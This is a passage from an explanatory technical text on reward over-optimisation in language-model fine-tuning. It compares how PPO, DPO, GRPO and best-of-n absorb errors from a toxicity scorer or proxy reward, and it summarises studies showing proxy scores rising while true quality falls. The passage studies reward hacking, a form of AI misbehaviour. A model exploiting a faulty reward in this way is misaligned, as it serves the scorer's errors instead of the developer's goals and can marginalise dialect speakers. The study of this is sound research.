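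Welbl and colleagues didn't test PPO or DPO, so the size of the damage may differ with those methods. The cause still applies, because any method that optimises the toxicity score also optimises for its errors. Average toxicity and MMLU scores don't show this damage, so detecting it requires measuring the model's performance on harmless text from the affected groups.

### What each route does with a wrong score

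Suppose the reward r is the quality q that the developer wants plus an error e made by the scorer. The best model under the shared objective is then proportional to

> π₀(y|x) · exp( q(x, y)/β ) · exp( e(x, y)/β )

The KL penalty does not distinguish quality from error in the toxicity score, and a smaller β amplifies both. If the reward is 1 minus toxicity and the reference model writes each of Sap and colleagues' two phrases half the time, the best model writes the phrase in African American English 29% of the time at β = 1 and about 1% of the time at β = 0.2. PPO, if it optimises well, approaches this result because the error is part of the reward it maximises.

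Preference pairs labeled by the scorer have the same error in their labels, since the scorer marks the other phrase as better every time. The labels don't record the size of the error, which can help or hurt.

A small, consistent bias does more harm when training uses preference pairs than when it uses the score as the reward. Suppose the scorer rates harmless text in a dialect 0.02 more toxic than equivalent text. With the score as the reward and β = 0.2, the best model would reduce the dialect's share from 50% to 47.5%. With DPO, the scorer always marks the dialect text as the more toxic of the two, so the dialect's share can keep falling. The bias can change a label only when the two outputs are nearly equally toxic, and ODPO would give those pairs less weight.

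Preference pairs are safer when the scorer makes a large error. If it assigns an extremely high raw logit to nonsense, that output can dominate a PPO update, whereas in a pair the error only makes it the preferred output in one comparison. GRPO also reduces the error's effect by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

How far the score can be trusted also depends on where the training samples come from. PPO, GRPO and online DPO keep sampling from the current model, so if it produces text that scores better than it should, training makes such text more common in the next round of samples. Offline DPO can learn only from the scoring errors in its fixed pairs, so it is less able to find new ones, but nothing corrects it if it moves towards text that the pairs don't cover.

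### Over-optimisation curves for PPO and best-of-n

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with human judges, because they would have to rate outputs at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

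They compared PPO with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the distribution of the outputs, with a KL divergence of

> log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so strong optimisation by this method takes a great deal of computation.

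With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, flattened and eventually fell, most clearly with the smaller proxies. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

> best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)  PPO: d · (a − b·log d)

Here a describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training comparisons generally gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

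The formulas imply that the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for PPO. If they still hold well past the peak, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for PPO. This doesn't make PPO safer, because PPO can easily reach large divergences and generally moved further in KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

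Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They ran most of their PPO experiments without the penalty and warned that this result might depend on the settings. The result suggests that β limits how far a model exploits a faulty reward but does not steer training toward real quality and away from the reward's errors.

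Gao and colleagues' experiment is an imperfect guide to toxicity classifiers. Their proxies were trained on outputs of the starting model, whereas Perspective was trained on online comments and was outside its intended domain even before fine-tuning began. In Welbl and colleagues' study, human ratings kept improving on average as the automatic score fell, so a downturn like the one in Gao's curves isn't inevitable at the levels of optimisation that people use. The first harm to appear was to the range of text that the models could handle.

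### The curves for DPO and its relatives

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used human preference pairs, many values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

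As KL divergence increased, the win rate first rose and then fell for all three losses. With win rate in place of the gold score, the formula for PPO also fitted these curves reasonably well. With a small β, models often did best after training on only about a quarter of the data and then got worse before any pair was repeated, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The smallest model was the most vulnerable to this decline. IPO was less vulnerable than the other two losses, as expected from its finite target.

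The likely cause is the coverage problem described earlier. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed in a small artificial problem that DPO can shift probability to sequences that never appear in the training data, so the decline can occur even when the labels are good. When the pairs are made with a scorer, the scorer's mistakes are an additional source of error.

The two sets of curves can't show which route over-optimises more, because the experiments used different tasks, models and label sources. They also measured quality differently. The 2022 experiment had an exact standard, while the 2024 one relied on GPT-4, which has its own biases. A fair test would use the same proxy scorer to reward PPO and to label DPO's pairs, then measure both with a separate gold scorer at the same KL divergence.

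### What human pairs change

Pairs labelled by people don't contain the classifier's errors, because the classifier isn't used to choose the winner. A person can recognise a quotation, a reclaimed slur or a football club's name that a classifier misjudges. When a classifier decides which answer in each pair is less safe, as in Badrinath and colleagues' data, some apparent conflicts between human preference and safety may be cases in which the person was right.

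But the classifiers learned from human labels, and collecting new labels doesn't remove the raters' blind spots. Raters who aren't told a tweet's dialect would probably show the same bias when comparing responses. Their comparisons also reflect preferences unrelated to toxicity, such as a preference for longer answers.

The toxicity score also depends on who rates the comments. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A majority vote would hide this difference, even with more labels from the same mix of people.

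Disagreement does help DPO if the dataset keeps every rater's answer, because mixed labels keep the best margin finite.
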